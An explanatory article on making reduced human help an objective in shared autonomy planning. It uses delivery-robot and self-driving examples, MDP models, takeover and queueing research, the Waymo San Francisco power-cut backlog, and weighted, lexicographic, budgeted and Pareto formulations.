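# Reducing the need for human help as an objective in shared autonomy planning

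## When do two plans earn the same reward but need different amounts of human help?

A semi-autonomous system is a machine or program that can act alone under some conditions but may need a person's help to complete its task, such as a delivery robot that drives itself along corridors but cannot press a lift button, or a car that drives itself only on certain roads. Such a system often has more than one good plan. Two routes may bring a parcel to the same office at the same time, even though one requires somebody to hold three doors open and the other requires no help. A planner that compares plans only by how well they do the task rates these routes equally. Reducing the need for human help, as an objective in planning, means also giving some weight to how much help each plan requires.

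Help can be information, a physical action or taking the controls, and the person who gives it is the helper. An operator is a trained helper who can take control of the system, often from a distance. A handover is a transfer of control between person and machine, in either direction.

### Why autonomous systems need people

Many systems called autonomous are semi-autonomous, as Zilberstein pointed out in *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2015). A Roomba robot vacuum, for example, can get stuck in a tight corner, come to a flight of stairs, or develop a sensor fault that only a technician can repair.

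Zilberstein gave three general reasons for needing a person. First, a person may be better at observing or inferring what is happening. His example, from a 2012 talk, is a car that has to distinguish a plastic bag blowing across the road, which it may ignore, from a police officer signalling it to stop. Second, a person may be able to do things that the machine cannot, such as climb stairs. Third, a person may do the same thing more competently, such as removing a stuck light bulb without breaking it. The law can also require a person. At that time, California required a test driver in Google's self-driving car, although the car could complete whole trips alone.

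Planners differ in whether their models include people. Zilberstein's type I systems plan as if the machine were the only actor. When the Curiosity rover on Mars detects certain irregularities, for example, it enters a safe mode, reports to Earth and waits while engineers assess the situation and construct a new plan. The rover depends on the engineers, but its own planning doesn't represent them. A type II system models human actions and the uncertainty about them. A simple example is a vacuum cleaner that texts its owner to ask to be carried to the second floor and includes the wait in its plan. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Cooperative Control and Adjustable Autonomy*, by Mouaddib, Zilberstein and colleagues, had already described a planner of this sort for robots that explore terrain with regions too complex or risky for them. Its plans include the robot's actions and when to request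 a supervisor's attention or transfer control. Only a type II planner can compare plans by the help they need, because a type I planner's model doesn't include help.

Needing help does little harm as long as help can still work. A system is in a live state if it can still reach its goal, with human help if necessary, and in a dead end otherwise. A rover in safe mode that keeps its battery charged is in a live state, however long it stands still, while a rover with an empty battery and no way to charge it is in a dead end. Zilberstein calls a type II system strong if it always avoids dead ends, and weak otherwise. This label assumes that the helper acts eventually, though perhaps late or with mistakes. A strong system has to withstand both delays and mistakes, for instance by idling until somebody comes and by overriding actions that lead to dead ends. So a robot that can wait up to an hour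 for a reply is strong if replies always come within the hour, and weak if they can take a day.

### Two directions of assistance

Shared autonomy is the usual name for an arrangement in which a person and a machine divide control of one system or pass it back and forth. *Enabling and Assessing Trust when Cooperating with Robots in Disaster Response (EASIER)* (2022) observes that definitions of the term are rough and differ. The term is confusing partly because either the person or the machine can be the one helping the other.

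Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, studied a robot arm that helps a person eat. The person steers the arm with a joystick towards one of several bites of food, and the robot has to infer which one from the joystick movements. An older method waited until it could predict a single bite with confidence, and in this experiment it assisted only 31 per cent of the time on average. The new method turned the fork the right way and moved it towards all the bites while the choice was still open. With the new method, people reached their food faster and used the joystick less.

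*A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) describes a system in which the person assists the robot. For each attempt at a task, such as driving to a goal, the robot either runs one of its own controllers or asks a human to steer it, with a penalty for using the human's time. The paper distinguishes this approach from methods that need an operator present at all times.

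Reducing the need for human help concerns cases where people assist machines. A robot driving to a goal has the same task whether or not anyone steps in, so a plan that needs no human help is at least conceivable. Less joystick work is welcome in the feeding experiment too, but every plan there needs the person, because the person's choice of bite defines the task.

Who assists whom also affects how control can pass between a person and a robot. *Flip Co-op* (2025) distinguishes methods that blend a person's commands with the robot's from methods that transfer authority between them. Blending keeps a person at the controls throughout, so a system meant to need people only occasionally has to transfer control or make requests that leave control where it is. The model in *From Proposal to Execution* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026) combines several of these forms. The robot can execute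 an action, advise one, or propose one and request authorisation, while the human can steer the robot, respond to a request for authorisation, or ask the robot for advice. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests that decision rules from shared autonomy could also govern when a software agent acts, requests information, seeks authorisation or returns control to its user.

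### States, actions and rewards

To compare plans exactly, planners commonly use a Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical model of decisions made one after another. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), a textbook on how machines learn from reward, has a chapter on MDPs, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*.

A state describes everything about the present situation that is relevant to what can happen next. For a delivery robot, it might include the robot's position, its battery charge and whether the parcel is on board. An action is one of the choices available in that state. Each action leads, with certain probabilities, to a new state and a reward, which is a single number. The notation p(s′, r | s, a) means the probability of arriving in state s′ with reward r after taking action a in state s. These probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how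 the system got there, which is called the Markov property.

A policy, or plan, is a rule that gives an action for every state. Because outcomes depend partly on chance, the same policy can earn a different total reward each time it is used. Planners therefore compare policies by expected value, the probability-weighted average of the possible totals. If a task has no natural end, a discount rate γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less, and the total becomes R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total from any state. Each state has only one highest attainable value, but *Finite Markov Decision Processes* points out that many policies may attain it.

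In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent cannot see the state directly and receives only observations that depend on it (*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, 2026).

Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein (2016), in *Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems*, modeled a semi-autonomous car as an MDP. Each state records the situation on the road and whether the human or the vehicle is in control. Each action specifies what to do now and who should be in control next. While control stays where it is, the next state depends on the abilities of whoever is driving. Control changes only if somebody tries to transfer it. A further probability, ρ, governs whether the handover succeeds, because the human may be distracted or the time may run out.

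In this model, a live state is one in which whoever is in control can drive. The human can drive on every road, but the vehicle can drive only on some. A policy is strong if it guarantees live states, and the system is strong if its optimal policy is. One assumption is that the car can always break off a handover safely by pulling over. Without some such assumption, a single inattentive driver could leave the car unable to continue on an otherwise good route.

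### Four plans for one delivery

Suppose that a robot has to bring a parcel to an office on an upper floor and has four plans.

| Plan | What the robot does | Task value | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIFT | Takes the lift and asks passers-by to press the buttons | 95 | Two requests of 1 minute each |
| RAMP | Drives up a steep ramp, where it may get stuck | 95 | A 0.2 chance of one 10-minute remote takeover |
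| RECEPTION | Goes past the front desk and asks the receptionist to open a gate | 95 | One request of half a minute |
| NIGHT | Waits until night, when the way is clear, and delivers later | 94 | None |

The task value is the expected task reward, which the planner maximises before it counts any penalty for human help. For RAMP it is an average over two outcomes. If a clean run up the ramp is worth 96, and a run with a takeover is worth 91 because the parcel arrives late, the expected value is 0.8 × 96 + 0.2 × 91 = 95. This value includes the delay caused by the takeover but not the operator's ten minutes.

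LIFT, RAMP and RECEPTION each earn a task reward of 95, and NIGHT earns 94. A planner that maximizes task reward may return whichever of the first three its program examined first. Choosing among them at random each day would also be optimal, and more computing time would not break the tie. But the three plans demand very different amounts of help from the people in the building. RECEPTION takes one interruption and half a minute, while LIFT takes two interruptions and two minutes. RAMP usually needs no help, but it occasionally occupies an operator for ten minutes, and somebody has to be available for that. How it compares with the other two depends on how one measures help. The planner will always reject NIGHT, the only plan that never needs help, because it earns one point less.

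Two plans can earn the same reward but need different amounts of human help when the reward covers the task but not the helper's effort. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* advises designers to use reward to express what they want achieved, not how. This is sound advice for a chess program, which may learn to capture pieces and lose the game if it earns points for captures. But when a robot works among people, designers who follow this advice can easily treat the helpers' work as part of the "how" and leave it out of the reward.

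In one of the chapter's examples, a robot collects empty drink cans in an office. It can search for cans, which drains its battery, or wait for someone to bring it one. When its battery is low, it can also recharge. The robot earns 1 point per can and loses 3 points if its battery runs out and someone has to rescue it. It loses no points when people bring it cans. Suppose that a search on a high battery yields three cans and always leaves the battery low, a search on a low battery always ends in a rescue, waiting yields one can, and γ is ½. Starting on a low battery, a robot that always waits earns 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, and a robot that alternates between recharging and searching earns 0 + 3/2 + 0 + 3/8 + … = 2. No policy earns more, so both are optimal, even though the first robot relies on office staff for every can and the second needs no human help.

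The numbers in that example are hand-picked, but there are two reasons to expect ties or near-ties even without choosing numbers to produce them. First, task rewards are often coarse. Rigter and colleagues treat each attempt as a success or a failure, and to keep their experiments simple they assume that a human at the controls always succeeds. An autonomous controller that also never failed would tie with the human exactly, and only the separate penalty for human time would distinguish them. Second, human help can raise the reward of a worse plan to match that of a better one. Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib (2026), in *A Conceptual Framework for Shared Autonomy*, describe a snow-covered bridge that the robot can cross only if a human steers it. Without help, the bridge would be a much worse route than a dry detour. With a good operator it may be just as good, and the two routes then differ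 almost entirely in the operator's work, which the task reward omits.

A type II planner is therefore necessary but not sufficient, since its model can include human actions without penalising them. In the driving example of Wray and colleagues, each road is weighted by the time it takes. If only time counts, two forty-minute routes earn the same reward even when the driver has to take the wheel for half of one and none of the other. In 2015, Zilberstein noted that researchers had found ways to reduce how often or how long a robot asks for help, but had not yet developed planners that minimise the burden on people over a whole task and respect the limits on when control can safely change hands.

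One could argue that the plans tie only because the reward is incomplete. Completing it requires measuring help and deciding how much to weigh it against the task. Almost any positive weight favors RECEPTION over LIFT, because RECEPTION needs fewer requests and less time at no loss to the task. NIGHT is a harder case, because choosing it means delivering a slightly worse result to avoid disturbing anyone.

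## What does a request for help cost?

It is easy to prefer RECEPTION to LIFT, but whether RECEPTION also needs less help than RAMP depends on what the planner measures. It could measure the number of requests, minutes of attention, the worst case, the effort of switching between jobs, waiting time, or the risk that something goes wrong during the transfer of control.

### Requests, minutes and worst cases

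The number of requests is the easiest measure to collect, since the machine can log every request it sends. Of the three plans that tie on task reward, RAMP makes the fewest requests, averaging 0.2 per delivery against 1 for RECEPTION and 2 for LIFT. But pressing a lift button counts the same as a ten-minute rescue.

Measuring help in minutes of attention avoids this defect. RECEPTION takes half a minute and LIFT takes two. RAMP has a 0.2 probability of taking ten minutes, so it also takes two on average. RECEPTION therefore becomes the best plan, and RAMP drops from first to a tie with LIFT for last.

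An average of two minutes describes RAMP badly, though, because each delivery takes either none of an operator's time or ten minutes of it. The worst case, meaning the most help that a single delivery can require, is half a minute for RECEPTION, two minutes for LIFT and ten for RAMP. The worst case matters most when the helper has other duties. For example, a nurse who can spare two minutes at almost any time may never be able to leave a patient for ten.

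Rare but long takeovers also require somebody to be available. If a robot makes twenty deliveries a day by the ramp, the probability that none of them needs a takeover is 0.8²⁰, or about 1 per cent. An operator therefore has to be on call all day, although the expected work is only 40 minutes. The employer pays for all the hours on call, but counting requests or minutes of work leaves those hours out.

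### The cost of switching

Timing the receptionist from when she reaches for the gate button leaves out the time she spends stopping what she was doing, working out what the robot wants, and finding her place again afterwards. The simplest way to include this time is to add a fixed switching cost of s minutes to every request. The expected cost of a delivery is then 0.5 + s for RECEPTION, 2 + 0.2s for RAMP and 2 + 2s for LIFT.

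| Plan | Expected requests | Expected minutes | Most minutes in one delivery | Expected cost if s = 1 | Expected cost if s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIFT | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| RAMP | 0.2 | 2 | 10 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| RECEPTION | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| NIGHT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

RAMP becomes the better plan when 2 + 0.2s is less than 0.5 + s, which happens when s exceeds 1.875 minutes. For a receptionist whose job consists largely of interruptions, s may be close to zero. For somebody checking a column of figures, two minutes doesn't seem a high estimate. The choice between the plans therefore depends on something about the helper that the robot cannot observe directly.

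Using the same s for every request is also a simplification. An operator who takes over a robot stuck on a ramp has to understand its position from camera images, which is surely harder than recognising a robot at a gate. If taking over on the ramp costs ten minutes instead of s, RAMP costs 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 4 minutes, and it beats RECEPTION only if interrupting the receptionist costs more than 3.5 minutes.

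*A User Modeling Approach for Reasoning about Interaction Sensitive to Bother* (Cohen, Jung and colleagues, 2011) uses a richer measure called bother cost. The model multiplies a base cost for the type of request by the person's unwillingness to be interrupted and by a factor for what the person is attending to at the time. It then adds an amount that grows with how much the system has already bothered that person, with older requests counting for less.

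To see the effect of that last part, suppose that each request has a base cost of 1 and that its weight halves every hour. If a robot asks once an hour, the accumulated bother just before each new request is ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1. Asking four times as often, every 15 minutes, raises this more than fivefold, to about 5.3.

RECEPTION looks less attractive on this measure because every request goes to the same person. Twenty deliveries a day take only ten minutes of the receptionist's time, but they interrupt her twenty times. LIFT needs forty button presses for the same deliveries, but they are spread over whoever is passing. A planner can't account for this difference if it only adds up minutes across the whole building or treats each delivery separately. It has to keep some record of past requests in its state.

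### Taking control of a moving car

A receptionist who needs a few seconds to collect her thoughts delays the robot by a few seconds, but a driver who takes control of a moving car has to act correctly from the start. The takeover therefore carries its own risk, apart from the minutes of driving that follow. Suppose that two forty-minute routes each require twenty minutes of human driving, but the driver takes over once on the first route and four times on the second. The second route has four times as many takeovers that can go wrong.

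The problem is most acute in what engineers call conditional automation, or Level 3. The car drives itself and the driver may read or watch a film, but she has to take over when the car issues a takeover request. (At Level 2, which is the level of most driver-assistance systems now on the road, she has to watch the road throughout.)

Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?*, measured how quickly people can make sense of a traffic scene they have just started watching. They showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane road, lasting from 1 to 20 seconds, then asked them to place the other cars on a plan of the road. People placed the cars more accurately after longer clips, up to about 7 to 12 seconds, but their judgements of the other cars' speeds were still improving at 20 seconds. The participants had nothing else to do and no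 car to control, so a driver who has just put down a phone may well need longer.

Drivers often respond much sooner than that. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 studies of the time between a request and the driver's response. Drivers were slower when they had a device in their hands or were doing something that took their eyes off the road. They were faster when the situation was urgent and when they had already done a takeover in the same experiment. A fast response is not entirely reassuring, though, because urgency makes drivers take the wheel sooner without shortening the time they need to judge the speed of the car behind.

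*Your Interface, Your Control* (Gomaa, Engel and colleagues, 2025) tested how much warning to give and where to show it. In two driving-simulator experiments, participants typed text or did a visual search task while the car drove itself through rural and urban scenes. In one experiment, with 37 people, the car gave 4, 8 or 12 seconds' notice. In the other, with 29 people, the warning appeared either in the driver's line of sight or on a tablet beside the steering wheel. The researchers recorded reaction times, driving performance, eye movements, brain activity and participants' own reports of their workload.

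No single warning setting suited every situation. For takeovers without an immediate hazard in complex surroundings, Gomaa and colleagues recommend a longer warning in the driver's line of sight. For hazardous events in simple surroundings, they recommend a shorter warning on the lower display. They also cite an earlier finding that drivers on curved roads responded more slowly to urgent signals than to non-urgent ones. These are simulator results from small groups, so I would not want a planner to use their exact timings, but they are evidence against giving every handover the same fixed cost.

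A quick response can also be a bad one. In *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that cars commonly check for hands on the wheel and eyes on the road, although earlier research found both to be weak signs of a safe takeover. They also cite an attempt to use physiological and traffic data to predict whether control would be good or bad in the first three seconds. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was only 64 per cent.

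Their own method models three driver limits: errors in judging distance, a strong reaction to objects that approach quickly, and a delay between deciding and acting. The software re-estimates these limits during the takeover from the driver's steering and pedal movements. In a study with 41 people, it detected more of the hazardous takeovers, and detected them earlier, than versions with fixed settings. If a car can predict a bad takeover, it can correct the steering or brake in time, which makes handovers less risky without reducing their number.

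A car can also ask its driver whether he is ready. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026), a review of earlier research, describes a car that approaches roadworks and asks its driver to pause a film and look ahead. The driver glances up and replies that he is ready, which may mean that he understands the situation or only that he is being cooperative. A further question might settle the matter, but it would also use some of the attention and time he needs for the takeover.

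### A model with a price on switching

Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, put the cost of switching directly into the quantity that a planner minimises. Their model records the physical state x, such as a drone's height and speed, and whether the human or the machine is in control. At each step, the human and the machine can each do nothing or act to bring about a switch. The cost of a step is

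g(x, who is in control) + h, if the human acts, + a, if the machine acts.

Here g measures how well the control task is going, h is the human's switching cost (such as the effort of redirecting attention), and a is the machine's switching cost.

Suppose the machine is in control, and let Δ be the expected saving in future costs if the human takes over now. There are three options. If neither acts, the net saving is zero. If both act, the handover is certain, and the net saving is Δ − h − a. If only the human acts, the attempt to override the machine costs h and succeeds with probability p, so the net saving is pΔ − h. Banik and Hovakimyan use p as a rough summary of how likely the human is to intervene, which depends on trust, workload and other things that the model leaves out.

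An override is better than doing nothing if Δ is greater than h/p. It is better than an agreed handover if Δ is less than a/(1 − p), because above that value the certainty of a handover is worth the machine's switching cost. Both conditions can hold only if p is greater than h/(h + a). With h = 0.3 and a = 0.2, this threshold is 0.6. A human with p = 0.7 should override when Δ is between about 0.43 and 0.67. With p = 0.3, an override is never the best option, and an agreed handover is best once Δ exceeds 0.5.

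Returning control from the human to the machine also has a cost. Both must act, so the switch is worthwhile only if the machine's advantage is greater than h + a. Between these limits, whoever has control should keep it, even if the other would do slightly better. A planner without switching costs would transfer control whenever the other gained a slight advantage.

Banik and Hovakimyan tested the method on a simulated drone that had to descend to a target height, and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. Their policy had a total cost of 40.5, which is 6 per cent lower than with the human always in control (43.2) and 11 per cent lower than with the machine always in control (45.6). The paper's conclusion gives much larger reductions, which don't match its table of results. Under their policy, the human was in control 56 per cent of the time, and control switched between human and machine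 an average of 1.8 times per run.

A simpler rule, which called in the human whenever the drone was too far from its target state, had the highest cost, 55.3. Banik and Hovakimyan attribute this to unnecessary switches. But the simple rule switched only 0.92 times per run, about half as often as their own policy, so the timing of the switches probably mattered more than their number. A planner that only minimises the number of handovers could also time them badly.

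No people took part in this experiment. The "human" was a second control program that reacted strongly and at high cost, and the values of h, a and p were chosen by hand. The descent lasted three seconds. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, people needed more than twice that long to take in a traffic scene. The model shows how to use a switching cost once somebody has measured it, but offers no evidence of how large that cost is for a real operator.

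### One helper, many machines

So far each request has affected one machine and one person. When several machines share a helper, a request also delays the others.

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human-Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, described this situation with two durations. Neglect time is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to bring it back to that level. Fan-out, the number of robots that one person can serve, is then

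fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

If a robot works alone for 28 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention, its cycle lasts 30 minutes. Fifteen two-minute turns fit into that cycle, so the fan-out is 28/2 + 1 = 15. If the operator needs one more minute to understand each robot's situation after switching to it, the interaction time rises to 3 minutes and the fan-out falls to about 10.

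Fan-out is an upper limit because it assumes that requests never overlap and the operator never rests. In practice, requests bunch together. The simplest model of this is the M/M/1 queue, in which requests arrive independently at random, one helper handles them in order, and the time each one takes varies randomly around an average. If λ requests arrive per hour and the helper can complete μ per hour, the mean time from request to completion is 1/(μ − λ) hours.

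A helper who needs two minutes per request on average can complete 30 an hour. The last column of the table gives the delay that one additional request causes to the other machines. For a small lasting increase in requests, this delay averages λ/(μ − λ)² hours per additional request.

| Requests per hour | Share of time the helper is busy | Mean time from request to completion | Delay to other machines from one more request |
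|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 40% | 3.3 minutes | 2.2 minutes |
| 24 | 80% | 10 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 29 | 97% | 60 minutes | 29 hours |

In every row, each request takes the helper two minutes. At 12 requests an hour, most of the delay caused by a request falls on the machine that made it. At 24, that machine waits 10 minutes and delays the others by a total of 40 minutes. A machine's task reward usually includes its own delay, as RAMP's did through late parcels, but it does not include the delay to other machines. A planner that considers one machine at a time will therefore request help too often when the helper is busy. Planning for the whole group, including which robot the operator should serve, is a separate problem.

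Long requests do more harm than short ones, even when they take the same total time. If one operator handles all the requests from fifteen deliveries an hour, LIFT produces 30 one-minute requests and RAMP produces an average of three ten-minute takeovers, so either plan keeps the operator busy for half the hour. If requests arrive at random, the average wait before the operator can start is λE[S²]/(2(1 − ρ)), where λ is the arrival rate, E[S²] is the average of the squared durations, and ρ is the share of time the operator is busy. The average wait is half a minute for LIFT and five minutes for RAMP.

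These formulas give long-run averages. They overstate the delay in a small fleet because a robot that is already waiting sends no new requests. They can also badly understate the delay when one event makes every robot need help at once, because the requests are then no longer independent.

### The San Francisco power cut

This happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of the city and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, programs them to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car first asks a remote employee to confirm that it may proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests for confirmation rose sharply and created a backlog. Some cars waited so long that they added to the congestion.

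Waymo (2026) later gave California's Public Utilities Commission a more precise account. Some signals had failed by noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable difficulty. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal, and answers took longer than usual. Some cars stood still at dark intersections while they waited. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended the service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to their depots.

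Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of needing outside assistance. Not all of them were at dark signals, and Waymo notes that ordinary congestion caused some. After more than 96 per cent of the stops, the car drove on by itself. In the remaining cases, staff or emergency crews had to collect the car.

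SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported 63 cases in which people had to retrieve a car, which fits Waymo's percentage. It also stated that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, which does not fit, probably because it counted stops as cars. SFCTA reported that at least three cars obstructed emergency services, and that one of them delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The city's dispatchers called Waymo's line for emergency services 31 times to get cars moved, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that they waited 53 minutes in at least one case.

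Each confirmation probably took little work. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution when it began operating, and found that they worked in smaller power cuts. The requests became a problem because hundreds of cars sent them at once. Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

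A queue of this kind can be shortened by answering requests in a better order as well as by adding staff. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so an employee might have to free one particular car before the rest could move. A system that treats every car as independent would not account for this. Smith also suggested, explicitly as speculation, that poor sorting and assignment of requests may have made the delays worse than the staff shortage alone would have.

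Waymo's main remedy was to make these requests unnecessary. It can now mark an area as having a power cut, and ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) quotes its director of product management as saying that cars with this information need not contact remote assistance at dark signals. In the M/M/1 example, either receiving five fewer requests an hour or completing five more reduces the mean time from 60 minutes to 10. But staff numbers have to grow with the number of cars, whereas a single message can give all the cars the information they need.

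The harm done by waiting also depends on what the machine can do in the meantime. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, told Senator Edward Markey that a truck without an answer carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo wrote to him that its cars settle the vast majority of their requests themselves before an employee answers. Such requests cause almost no delay, but at the dark intersections some cars stopped and waited for a reply. A count of requests does not distinguish those that can block a street from those that can't.

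A remote helper's answer can also be wrong. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after a remote employee had given the car incorrect information. The report also lists average one-way transmission delays of 100 to at least 300 milliseconds for the companies that supplied figures. These delays matter for steering a car remotely, but they are much shorter than a wait of several minutes for an employee to become free.

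Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported that about 70 remote-assistance employees were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars that gave more than 400,000 rides a week. By September, Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* reported a fleet of more than 3,800 cars but still cited the earlier staffing figure. The February figures give about 43 cars per employee on duty, but this ratio is not Waymo's fan-out, because not every car is on the road at once and some of the 70 also deal with collisions and the police. The same figures imply about 34 rides for each hour that an employee is on duty. The employee's workload depends on the number of requests per ride, which Waymo has not published. All seven companies that Markey's office asked refused to disclose how often their remote staff help.

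## How can a planner put the task first and human help second?

If the planner measures help in expected minutes of attention, RECEPTION (task value 95, half a minute) beats LIFT and RAMP (95, 2 minutes each). Whether it also beats NIGHT (94, no help) depends on how the planner combines task value with help.

### Weights, orders, slack and budgets

Let V be a plan's expected task reward and H the expected minutes of help it needs. A weighted sum combines them as V − λH, where λ is the task reward the designer would give up to save one minute of help. RECEPTION scores 95 − 0.5λ and NIGHT scores 94, so the planner chooses RECEPTION if λ is below 2 and NIGHT if it is above 2. Any ordinary MDP solver can solve this problem because the penalty becomes part of the reward. Choosing λ is hard because weights of 1.9 and 2.1 look almost alike but produce different plans, and a building manager is unlikely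 to know which one matches her preferences.

A strict lexicographic order works like a dictionary, where the second letter of a word matters only among words with the same first letter. The planner finds the highest attainable V and, among the plans that reach it, chooses the one with the lowest H. Here it discards NIGHT and chooses RECEPTION, and it would do so even if NIGHT had a value of 94.999.

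The planner can relax this priority by allowing some slack, δ, in task value. It keeps every plan whose task value is within δ of the best, then chooses the one that needs the least human help. With δ = 1, it keeps all four plans and chooses NIGHT.

With a help budget, the planner instead maximises V among plans that need no more than a set amount of help. Suppose the budget is an average of 0.25 minutes per delivery. NIGHT is the only one of the four plans that fits, but the planner can do better by choosing randomly between NIGHT and RECEPTION. If it chooses RECEPTION with probability p, it expects to use 0.5p minutes of help and earn 94 + p. The budget allows p up to ½, which gives an expected value of 94.5. If every delivery has to stay within the budget, choosing randomly doesn't work, because half the deliveries would use half a minute of help.

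| Formulation | Choice | Expected task value | Expected minutes of help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, λ below 2 | RECEPTION | 95 | 0.5 |
| Weighted sum, λ above 2 | NIGHT | 94 | 0 |
| Strict order | RECEPTION | 95 | 0.5 |
| Order with slack of 1 | NIGHT | 94 | 0 |
| Budget of 0.25 minutes, on average | RECEPTION or NIGHT with equal chance | 94.5 | 0.25 |
| Budget of 0.25 minutes, on every delivery | NIGHT | 94 | 0 |

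A budget limits help but does not minimise it. With an average budget of 2 minutes, LIFT, RAMP and RECEPTION all fit and earn 95, so the planner faces the same tie as before. A budget can also be impossible to meet. If the building closed at night, no plan would meet a budget of 0.25 minutes.

Miura, Wray and Zilberstein, in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, show that an order with slack avoids this second problem. They assume that at least one policy is certain to reach the goal, and that any policy that might never reach it has an infinite cost on the first objective. An optimal policy that reaches the goal then exists for any amount of slack, because slack is measured from the best attainable result, so the best policy for the task is always within the slack.

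They recommend weights for a designer who knows the exact rate of exchange between the objectives, a budget for one who knows the limits in advance, and an order with slack for one who knows which objective matters more and how much of it she can accept losing. I think designers of delivery robots are usually in the last position, since most people could more easily say that a parcel may be a few minutes late than put a value on a minute of the receptionist's time.

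### The Pareto front

A designer who knows none of these things can first ask to see the Pareto front, which is the set of plans that no other plan dominates. One plan dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. RECEPTION dominates LIFT and RAMP, so the front consists of RECEPTION, NIGHT and the random mixtures of the two.

Fu and Topcu (2014), in *Pareto efficiency in synthesizing shared autonomy policies with temporal logic constraints*, applied this idea to a machine that shares control with an operator. They combined models of how the machine behaves under its own controller, how it behaves under the operator's control, and how the operator's attention changes when the machine requests it. The operator can take over only when paying enough attention. One objective is to complete the task quickly and with high probability, and the other is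 to keep the demand on the operator's attention low.

In one small example, a robot arm has to put one small and one large object into a box. The robot succeeds in 85 per cent of attempts with the small object and 50 per cent with the large one. The operator's rates are 95 and 75 per cent. A step counts as 10 units of effort if the operator is fully attentive at the end of it, and 5 otherwise.

A policy optimized only for speed requests the operator's attention at once and passes him both objects as soon as he is ready. One optimized only for effort leaves everything to the robot, which will fill the box eventually. Fu and Topcu combined the two, giving speed a weight of 0.8 and effort a weight of 0.2. The resulting policy still uses the operator for the large object. Once only the small one is left, it stops requesting his attention. If he is already attending, it lets him make one attempt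 while asking him to stand down. This division of labour is sensible because the operator raises the chance of success by 25 percentage points on the large object and by only 10 on the small one.

These weights are not used in an ordinary weighted sum, because a weighted sum can miss parts of the front. An example would be a fifth delivery plan, SIDE DOOR, with a task value of 94.2 and 0.3 minutes of help. None of the other four plans dominates it, but it beats RECEPTION only if λ exceeds 4, and it beats NIGHT only if λ is below ⅔, so no value of λ makes it the best plan.

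If the robot may randomise, it loses nothing by giving up SIDE DOOR. Choosing RECEPTION six times in ten and NIGHT otherwise also needs 0.3 minutes of help on average, and it earns 94.6. But adjusting λ in a weighted sum cannot make the planner prefer a mixture either. At λ = 2, RECEPTION, NIGHT and every mixture of them score exactly 94, and at any other weight one of the pure plans scores highest.

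Fu and Topcu used the Tchebycheff method instead. The planner first finds the best attainable result on each objective separately. For the deliveries, these are a value of 95 and 0 minutes of help. It then looks for the policy whose largest weighted shortfall from this ideal is smallest, with a small extra term that prevents it from returning a dominated policy. If the planner chooses RECEPTION with probability p, it falls short by 1 − p points and 0.5p minutes. The front spans 1 point and half a minute, and dividing by these ranges puts the shortfalls on a common scale, as 1 − p and p. With equal weights, the larger of the two is smallest at p = ½, the same mixture that the budget of 0.25 minutes produced. In Fu and Topcu's larger example, a robot crossing four kinds of terrain, all the policies they found were randomised.

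Their model discounts the operator's effort at the same rate as success, so later effort counts for less. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, a minute of help fourteen steps from now counts about half as much as a minute now. This can lead the planner to postpone requests for help that it could have avoided altogether.

### When a small weight is enough

A weighted sum is easy to solve, and it can enforce a strict order if λ is small enough, the number of policies is finite and the order is fixed. Let g be the gap in task value between the best policies and the next best, and let M be the largest difference in help between any two policies. If λ is less than g/M, the penalties of any two policies differ by less than g, so only policies with the highest task value can maximize the sum. Among those, the policy that needs the least help has the highest sum.

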